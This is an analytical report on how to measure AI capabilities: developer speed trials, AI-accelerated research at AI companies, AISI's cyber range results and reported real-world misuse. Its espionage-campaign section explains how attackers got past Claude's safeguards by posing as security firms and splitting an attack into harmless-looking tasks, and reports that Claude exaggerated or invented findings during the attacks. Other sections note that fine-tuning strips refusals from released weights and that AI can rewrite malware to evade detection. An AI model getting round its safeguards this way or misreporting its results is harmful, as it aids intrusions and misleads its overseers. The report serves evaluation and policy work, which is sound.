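The comparison also casts doubt on the explanation that large, complicated projects are much harder for agents than self-contained tasks. Under automatic scoring, the agent scored 38% on tasks averaging 1.3 hours, close to the 50% that the same model achieved on one-hour tasks in the earlier tests. It should have done far worse if the projects' size and complexity were a major obstacle. METR regards this as substantial evidence that the real tasks were no harder in their core logic. The 1.3 hours were a maintainer's time, not a newcomer's. Years of experience with a project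 make a person faster, which leaves less time for AI to save, but they don't seem to make the task itself harder for the agent.

Stricter scoring does not fully explain the slowdown either. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring the agent's work up to standard, or 26 minutes if the work had passed the tests. Maintainers had averaged 78 minutes from scratch. Starting from the agent's draft should therefore have saved time unless the developer spent at least 36 minutes or so prompting, waiting and reading. The screen recordings suggest that developers did spend time on these steps, but METR's estimates may also have been too low. The staff who made them could compare each draft with a finished human solution, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have.

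METR lists other reasons for caution. Both projects have stricter standards than much other software, METR chose tasks with many good automatic tests, and it used a simple scaffold that may have limited the model's performance.

Automatic tests of whether code works overestimate how much an agent helps a software company, but they could be a better guide than a maintainer's opinion to the threat from programs written to break into computers. Someone writing such a program doesn't need good documentation or tidy formatting, and may not care whether anyone can maintain the code next year.

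### The developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR calls the trial data an unreliable signal, so they don't establish that AI went from slowing developers down to helping them a little. METR believes developers probably were getting more help by early 2026, but it bases that mainly on conversations with them. The main problem with the data was the refusals mentioned earlier, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment even harder.

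Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

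When developers keep tasks that AI would speed up out of a trial, AI looks less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer leaves out two of the tasks AI speeds up, the researchers measure a saving of one hour out of eight, or 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

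The estimates don't show how much larger the true speedup is. Some developers reported very large gains, but the first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Their reports therefore can't safely replace the 4% estimate, even though that estimate isn't fair evidence that AI tools still gave programmers little help in early 2026.

### Finished tasks, faster researchers and faster progress

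Programming matters to AI safety partly because AI companies depend on it. If agents speed up AI research, that research could produce better agents, which could speed it up further. This loop is often called recursive self-improvement (RSI). At least one company, Anthropic, has a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy, so it matters what "accelerated" means.

People cite at least three things as evidence of acceleration: how often agents finish research tasks, how much faster researchers work with AI, and how quickly a company's models improve. Each can change without the others. Agents could finish more tasks without saving anyone time if checking their work took as long as doing it. Researchers could work twice as fast and still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Models could improve faster because a company had bought more chips, with no help from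 AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, separates some of these by sorting its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Its best-known figure is the rate at which agents completed research tasks that staff had given them, without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to an estimated 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

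OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents, and presumably they prefer those that agents do well. The 46% may therefore overstate how much of all research work agents could do. In METR's second trial, tasks that agents do well were the most likely to be missing, so METR's estimates probably understate how much time agents save.

The mix of tasks also affects the trend. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a team split its requests evenly between the two, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If it moved to four checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% even if the agents did not improve. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the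 reported gain may come from better delegation.

OpenAI's 46% and METR's time horizons come from different kinds of tasks, so we shouldn't expect the success rates to match, even for the same agent. METR's tasks were mostly self-contained and a program could score them, while OpenAI's came from its researchers' daily work. GPT-5 had a horizon of three hours in August 2025, meaning it succeeded at about half of METR's three-hour tasks. More than a year later, OpenAI's agents were finishing slightly under half of the tasks in the same range of lengths. Because the tasks differed, the similar rates don't show that agents stagnated.

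Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person and, as The Rundown AI points out, relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people delegated, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of the company's work, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are ahead.

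### How much faster researchers work

Neither percentage measures speed. Anthropic comes closer by reporting that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. More code isn't always more useful work, and writing code is only part of the job. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used similar reasoning to argue that faster coding need not raise research output by nearly as much, though some of his colleagues disagree.

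In a survey about AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten extra charts in an hour, when making them by hand would have taken a day. The speedup on those charts is large, but the researcher would never have spent a day on them, so the gain in value is much smaller. The gain in value can also exceed the speedup if AI makes possible a valuable project that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

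Surveys also have the weakness that the developer trial exposed. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### How much faster models improve

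METR directly assessed Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

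The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

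Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out. An inspector who could test only released models might therefore reach a different conclusion from one with access to the laboratory.

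The index consists of benchmark scores, so faster progress on it may not carry over to work with vaguer goals. AP (2026) left out this caveat when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR is less certain about what caused the acceleration than about its measurement. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, this implies that without AI the rate would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level. But METR didn't run an experiment, and it had no comparable company working without AI to set against Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

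If AI has doubled the rate of progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must contribute three units instead of one for total progress to double from two units to four.

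Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling their labour would not triple their discoveries. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, discoveries grow with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments stays fixed. Doubling the rate of discovery then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore starts with a range of roughly four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

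Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to this estimate. The agreement is only modest support, because the estimate depends heavily on its model's assumptions and the staff were judging their own speed, as METR's developers had in 2025. But the estimate does explain how an employee could honestly report working many times faster while the company's AI models improved only twice as fast.

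## Cyberattacks: test networks, safeguards and reports of real misuse

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had reported on recent misuse of its own models and said it had found no malicious cyber activity on the strongest of them. Although the results concern different companies' models, a government could easily think they conflict, because AISI's test shows that a leading model can attack a network by itself, while Anthropic's finding may suggest that nobody is using such models to do so.

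### The conditions behind a perfect score

Security specialists call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. AISI's range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI gave the model no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts Zero Energy with a small, weakly defended range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, as AISI reported in April. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak routes in Zero Energy for models to find.

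*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is almost certainly high, though it may be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Attempts are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60.

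*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many conditions AISI attached to the result. The most important is that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't reflect performance in public use, as AISI cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They apply most directly to an attacker who has the model without its protections, such as a group that has stolen it. An ordinary customer would have to get past the safeguards first.

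Also, no person or AI system was watching the network for intruders and responding to them, although its machines ran automatic protection software. The result therefore applies best to an organisation that can't afford a security team, or whose team is off duty.

Two models with the same perfect score could pose very different threats to a company with active defenders, because a slower attack gives them more time to notice it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would have about a 20% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a 42.6-hour attack about 1%.

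A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The result is therefore closer to the threat from someone who already has some access to the network, perhaps through a dishonest employee, than from a complete outsider. AISI could find out how much this mattered by fixing the router and running the test again.

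Some other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The result is therefore more relevant to organisations that are slow to install updates than to those that install them at once. Other differences from real networks could make the test easier or harder. Zero Energy had no employees to fall for a fake email and no forgotten old computers, both of which help real attackers. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

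Finally, AISI tested the models alone, so the test doesn't show whether they would give a human attacker any uplift, or how much. A skilled person directing a model might do better than the model did alone, but a state's best hackers might have broken into this network without AI.

### Hardened and fully hardened

AISI believes its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached "Critical", a level defined in OpenAI's safety policy. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

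Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones.

Both findings may be right. Zero Energy had strong defences, but it also had a misconfigured router, a missing protection and nobody monitoring it, so Irregular might not have called it fully hardened. The scaffolds and budgets may also have differed. To test this, AISI could repair the router, add a team of defenders and let Irregular use its own scaffold to run GPT-6 Astra on the network. If the model still succeeded every time, that would be good reason to think Irregular's tests had underestimated it.

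GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of Irregular's shorter network attack challenges but failed every run on Zero Energy. A long attack needs many steps to go right. If an attack had 50 steps, each with a 94% chance of success and no retries, only about 5% of attacks would succeed. This calculation underestimates the success rate because an agent can usually retry a failed step, but it shows how a small improvement on short tasks can produce a large one on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of the same short challenges.

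GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Attackers need to evade detection mainly when someone is watching, and nobody was watching on Zero Energy. The jump from total failure to total success on Zero Energy therefore doesn't show an equal improvement against a company with active defenders.

### A spying campaign that Anthropic detected

Misuse reports involve real targets, and sometimes real defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to the Chinese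 state.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes.

That figure measures a share of labour, not uplift. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, but that doesn't mean they could break into anything they couldn't have broken into before. The group was well funded and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and there was no similar group without Claude to compare it with.

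Even the gain in scale was probably less than five- to tenfold, because Claude made mistakes that people had to catch. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also make an agent's claim of success poor evidence, so an investigator needs confirmation from the victim or the victim's systems.

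A handful of intrusions among 30 targets doesn't measure the model's success rate. Claude may have failed at the other targets, but the group may instead have lost interest, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the group finished. Some intrusions may also have gone unconfirmed. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not what it did with other companies' models.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. The persistence of their activity eventually exposed them.

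Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, questioned Anthropic's account, saying that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report gave outsiders little they could check, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without these traces defenders couldn't tell whether they had been victims too.

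These are good reasons to be cautious about details such as the 80% to 90% figure, for which Anthropic is the only source. The complaint that the techniques were old is a weaker objection, because Anthropic acknowledged that the tools were ordinary and claimed only that an AI agent was operating them. Some researchers also doubted that agents could carry out a long series of steps without human input. AISI has since shown that newer models can, though that doesn't confirm what a model did in 2025.

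### What the 2026 reports add

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also selected these accounts from a larger set because they had enough information about them, so the percentages don't necessarily describe all misuse of Claude.

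Most of the accounts, 560 of them, used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. How often people use a model for a task is a poor guide to how well it can do the task. The models that beat Zero Energy handled the later stages of an attack, including moving between machines, without help. The count of 54 may be low because few of these users ever got inside a network, or because they moved between machines themselves.

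Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties and media. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. In another, a group in China that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations. Russian spies built a system in which AI agents rewrote their malware whenever security products began to detect it.

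In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in a heading of its 2026 report that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The two companies were describing different models and periods. Their claims also differed, because a model can let many more people carry out familiar attacks without inventing a new one. The WordPress case is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's assessment, but it happened several months later.

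Anthropic tries to measure uplift in these cases by judging how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an attack. There is no comparison group, so these judgments rest on expert opinion about what the attackers would have achieved without AI. They may well be right about a lone activist who suddenly starts doing the work of a team, but they are less convincing for Russian intelligence officers, who were breaking into networks long before they had AI.

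Some reports show only that someone tried to misuse a model. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that were "attempting" to develop malware with ChatGPT. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes an experimental program designed to avoid detection by having Google's Gemini model rewrite the program's code, but Google saw no sign that the program could yet compromise a victim's device. Such reports are good evidence of what people want to do but weak evidence of what the model can do. The risk scores that Guru and colleagues assign have the same limit, since they measure how worrying a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

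To show that a model has an ability, a report needs evidence that the attack worked and that the model did the part in question. The WordPress case comes close, because Anthropic could see Claude developing and debugging the attack, which then worked on real websites. The Chinese group's research is less certain. One of its automated systems produced more than a dozen "possible" unknown flaws in a month, but some or all of them may not be real.

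### How many reports to expect

When there are no reports at all, the question is how many we should have expected. A simple model is:

Expected reports = attempts × chance of success through the deployed system × chance of detection and publication

Suppose 100 people try to carry out a serious attack with a model. Each has a 2% chance of succeeding, and each success has a 30% chance of appearing in a published report. The expected number of reports is 0.6 (100 × 0.02 × 0.3). If the attempts are independent, the chance of no reports is about 55%.

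The model in this example could still be very capable, because the 2% might be the product of a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 40% chance of succeeding after that. The empty record therefore doesn't prove that the model can't help attackers.

With 10,000 attempts and the same percentages, we should expect 60 reports, and seeing none would be practically impossible. Having no reports would then be strong evidence that the success rate was much lower than 2%. If the success rate were 0.1%, we would expect three reports and have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so having no reports would make any rate much above 0.1% unlikely. With 100 attempts, it would make only rates above about 10% unlikely.

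The chance of detection also depends on the crime. Victims of extortion usually know about it, while a successful spy avoids notice.

The calculation assumes that each successful attack has an independent chance of being detected. In practice, a company either has a way to detect a certain kind of misuse or it doesn't. If there is a 70% chance that it doesn't, there is at least a 70% chance that it will record no attacks, however many succeed. More attempts make the absence of recorded attacks more informative only if we have reason to believe that someone could detect them.

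OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless. Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model and are used to bill the customer, so the activity appears to come from the keys' owner. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

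A report can also omit cyberattacks because it is about something else. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns, so it is not evidence that OpenAI looked for cyberattacks that month and found none.

The formula also helps explain Anthropic's finding that none of the malicious cyber activity it disrupted involved its Fable or Mythos models. These are Anthropic's most capable models, and they could be excellent hackers yet still be absent from misuse reports for several reasons. Low interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, which would lower an attacker's chance of success. The safeguards may also discourage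 people from trying, since an attacker can use an older model with fewer restrictions. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

### What safeguards change, and when they stop working

A new model can be more capable than the last without its public version being more dangerous, if the company also improves the safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

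Suppose an attacker who got past the safeguards had a 50% chance of success with Astra and a 10% chance with Sol. Including the chance of getting past the safeguards, the overall chance of success would be about 4% with either. A test with safeguards off would show a fivefold difference in ability, while misuse reports might show no difference. The test and the reports would both be accurate. Which one matters for a treaty depends partly on whether the treaty's threshold takes safeguards into account.

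Refusal rates alone don't capture how disguised requests and account monitoring affect a real attack, which takes many requests. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case disguised their requests as routine security work, and a high refusal rate on openly forbidden requests may not help much against that method. On the other hand, OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors their conversations over longer periods, so a persistent attacker may find that the model becomes less helpful.

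These safeguards depend on the company controlling the model. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own computers without the company's filters, monitoring or account bans. Further training can also remove most refusals, as Wallace and colleagues showed with gpt-oss. A stolen API key is less serious because the thief is still using the company's system, with most of its safeguards, and the company can cancel the key.

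Losing control of the weights also makes misuse harder to detect. The table below continues the invented example. After the theft, attackers no longer have to get past safeguards, so their chance of success rises from 2% to 40%. But the company can no longer see what they are doing, so the chance that a success leads to a published report naming the model falls from 30% to 3%.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Chance of a report | Successful attacks expected | Reports expected | Chance of no reports |
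|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, few attempts | 100 | 2% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Safeguards on, many attempts | 10,000 | 2% | 30% | 200 | 60 | almost 0% |
| Weights stolen, few attempts | 100 | 40% | 3% | 40 | 1.2 | 30% |

The theft makes successful attacks 20 times as common but only doubles the expected number of reports. There is a 30% chance that 40 successful attacks would produce no reports. A test with safeguards off, such as AISI's, is therefore much better evidence about the threat from stolen weights than a misuse record is.

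### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would break into huge numbers of websites before owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

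Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The successful attacks on the decoys prove that at least one person had a working method by then, but not whether that person used AI. The lack of reports about other websites is stronger evidence against mass attacks than against small, targeted ones. Suppose each compromised website had a 1% chance of being publicly reported within those five days. If attackers had compromised 1,000 sites, we would expect ten reports, and the chance of seeing none would be far below 1%. If spies had quietly compromised 20 carefully chosen sites, we would expect 0.2 reports, and the chance of seeing none would be 82%.

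So by late October there was good reason to doubt that mass exploitation had happened, but little reason to rule out targeted attacks. Five days is also a short time, since a victim may take weeks to discover an intrusion and longer to announce it.

The lack of reports doesn't prove that the fears were unfounded either. The warnings led some organisations to restrict their sites and presumably many others to install the fixes quickly, which left attackers with fewer targets. To learn how dangerous the flaws would have been without these precautions, we would need to know how quickly attackers broke into servers that nobody had fixed. The decoys are better evidence of that than the number of reported victims.

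The episode also produced evidence about two different abilities. The audits showed that experts using AI models could find critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. The lack of reported mass attacks that week is evidence about whether criminals could turn those flaws into working attacks and use them widely within days, while defenders were rushing to stop them. It doesn't show that AI models are poor at finding flaws, because experts had used them to find these flaws.

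## What a capability threshold refers to

Two treaties could both restrict models with "dangerous cyber capability" but define it differently, so different test results would matter under each. A treaty that restricted any model able to help experts find critical software flaws would cover the models in the PHP audits, but one that restricted models able to help criminals attack websites on a large scale might not.

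The most detailed thresholds so far are in AI companies' own safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Ability, help and risk

A capability threshold can refer to what a model can do by itself, how much it helps a certain kind of person, or the risk from the system as people use it. All three meanings appear in the leading companies' current policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's wording may change soon, since the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

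| Threshold | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" level | a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws "without human intervention" | the model and its tools |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" level | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | help to people with basic training |
| Anthropic, known types of biological and chemical weapon | ability to "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds" | help to people with basic training |
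| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", leading to extra expected harm | help to people with limited resources, and its consequences |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets" | the system as an organisation uses it |

Results from AISI's test network are good evidence about whether a model meets OpenAI's cyber threshold, because the models attacked the network with tools and without human help. They are less direct evidence about Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which requires "sufficient uplift" for attacks that cause severe harm. AISI had no comparison group of human hackers, so someone would still have to estimate what attackers could have done without the model.

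The threshold for misaligned AI is different again because it can depend on what a model is permitted to do. An unchanged model could cross it as soon as a company let the model manage the training of its successors. That change would show up in a check of the model's permissions but not in a test of its skills.

A threshold can also include alternative conditions, each of which needs its own evidence. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can make a biological threat from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment. A trial in which experts gained nothing from a model would therefore not show that it was below the threshold, because the model might still be able to make a threat using the equipment.

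### One trial under two thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons is about helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The one for novel weapons is about helping a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses this second threshold if it can replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to create a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19.

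Suppose researchers repeated the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues with a newer model, and 40% of novices completed the core tasks with it, compared with 7% without it. That would be strong evidence that the model had crossed the first threshold. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the participants would have worked with a harmless virus in an equipped laboratory, whereas Anthropic's wording includes obtaining and using a weapon.

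The same result would be almost no evidence about the second threshold. A team of recent PhDs can probably grow cells and assemble DNA already, so help with those tasks adds little. They need someone who can design something new, which nobody in the trial tried to do. Evidence about the second threshold would have to come from a different kind of test, such as OpenAI's attempt to measure whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments. A high score on that test would be little evidence about novices.

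So the two governments from the opening puzzle could both be right about this trial if one had the first wording in mind and the other had the second.

### Compared with what, and when

Thresholds based on how much a model helps people also need a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

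Suppose 5% of novices could complete a procedure with the tools of 2021, 20% could with last year's model, and 25% could with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools, which are OpenAI's comparator, but only 5 points over last year's model. Using a fixed date solves the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model seems to add little because the comparison group's tools keep improving.

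But nobody can give a comparison group the internet of 2021, because today's internet includes tutorials and answers that AI models wrote. A threshold tied to a fixed date also becomes less useful over time. Once one model has crossed it, nearly every later model will too, so it no longer helps anyone decide which new models need extra attention.

Google DeepMind deals with this by using a fixed baseline for the threshold and a more recent one for release decisions. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release would add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but several companies could each justify a release by pointing to the others.

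### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Benchmark scores and training records are therefore the most relevant evidence of whether a model meets the threshold. A trial with novices would matter more later, when the developer has to assess the model's risks.

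The definition compares models with one another, so it can include one of the most advanced models even if that model is no use to an attacker. In principle, it can also stop covering a dangerous model once more advanced ones appear. The European Commission can also designate models, and its criteria include the number of business users, which measures adoption rather than capability.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, asks companies that sign it to define their own risk levels. They must define these levels in terms of model capabilities, but may also include risk estimates or a model's tendency to behave badly. Two companies could therefore follow the code while measuring different things.

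The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that limits computation instead of testing capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. To prove a violation, an inspector would need records of how a company used its chips, so exam scores, human trials and misuse reports would be irrelevant.

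Such a rule is much easier to apply, and inspectors can enforce it before a dangerous model exists. But the number of calculations is only a rough guide to ability. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would fit under the limit in a little over two years. The draft also restricts some AI research, partly for this reason.

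### Who the attacker is

A threshold that refers to helping "novices" or "experts" is only as clear as those words. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of cyber attackers and of attackers using weapons of mass destruction from twelve AI developers' safety policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026.

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic described none for cyberattacks. Amazon's policy mentioned "a non-subject matter expert" for weapons. Meta's included "a group with extensive resources", without saying how extensive. Magic, a small developer, gave the most precise description, of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on attacking critical infrastructure.

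OpenAI and Microsoft also mostly describe attackers by their training, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. A virologist with no money is an expert under the first approach but a "low resourced" actor under the second. A millionaire who has never studied biology is a novice under the first and well resourced under the second. A trial could show a large benefit for one of these people and none for the other.

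Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes. Each has five levels, except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | writes prompts in an ordinary interface | achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | none | intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | one person or a few people | an institution of 100 or more |
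| Infrastructure | publicly available resources | large, permanent facilities |
| Money | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time | under 24 hours | over six months |

The attributes make it easier to see how much two tests differ. Most of the novices in the laboratory trial had little knowledge of the subject and used models through prompts. Each worked alone but had a well-equipped laboratory and eight weeks. When Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model, they assumed an attacker who could retrain it and had at least $1 million for computing. That attacker is near the top of Zhang's scale for technical sophistication and money. Because the two tests involve such different attackers, the results of one are little evidence of what the other's attacker could do.

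The description of the attacker also affects how a tester should score an agent, and can determine whether the agent seems harmless or dangerous. Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 would better represent what an attacker has the time and money to do. If an agent succeeds in 3% of independent attempts, it has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 95% chance in 100.

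The scheme allows 12,500 combinations of levels, which is too many to test, so a treaty would have to name the few that its members fear most. The scheme also covers attackers' resources and abilities but not their motives, so a bored student and a fanatic could have the same profile, although the fanatic would probably try harder. A treaty would still have to specify the harm, the AI system and the comparator.

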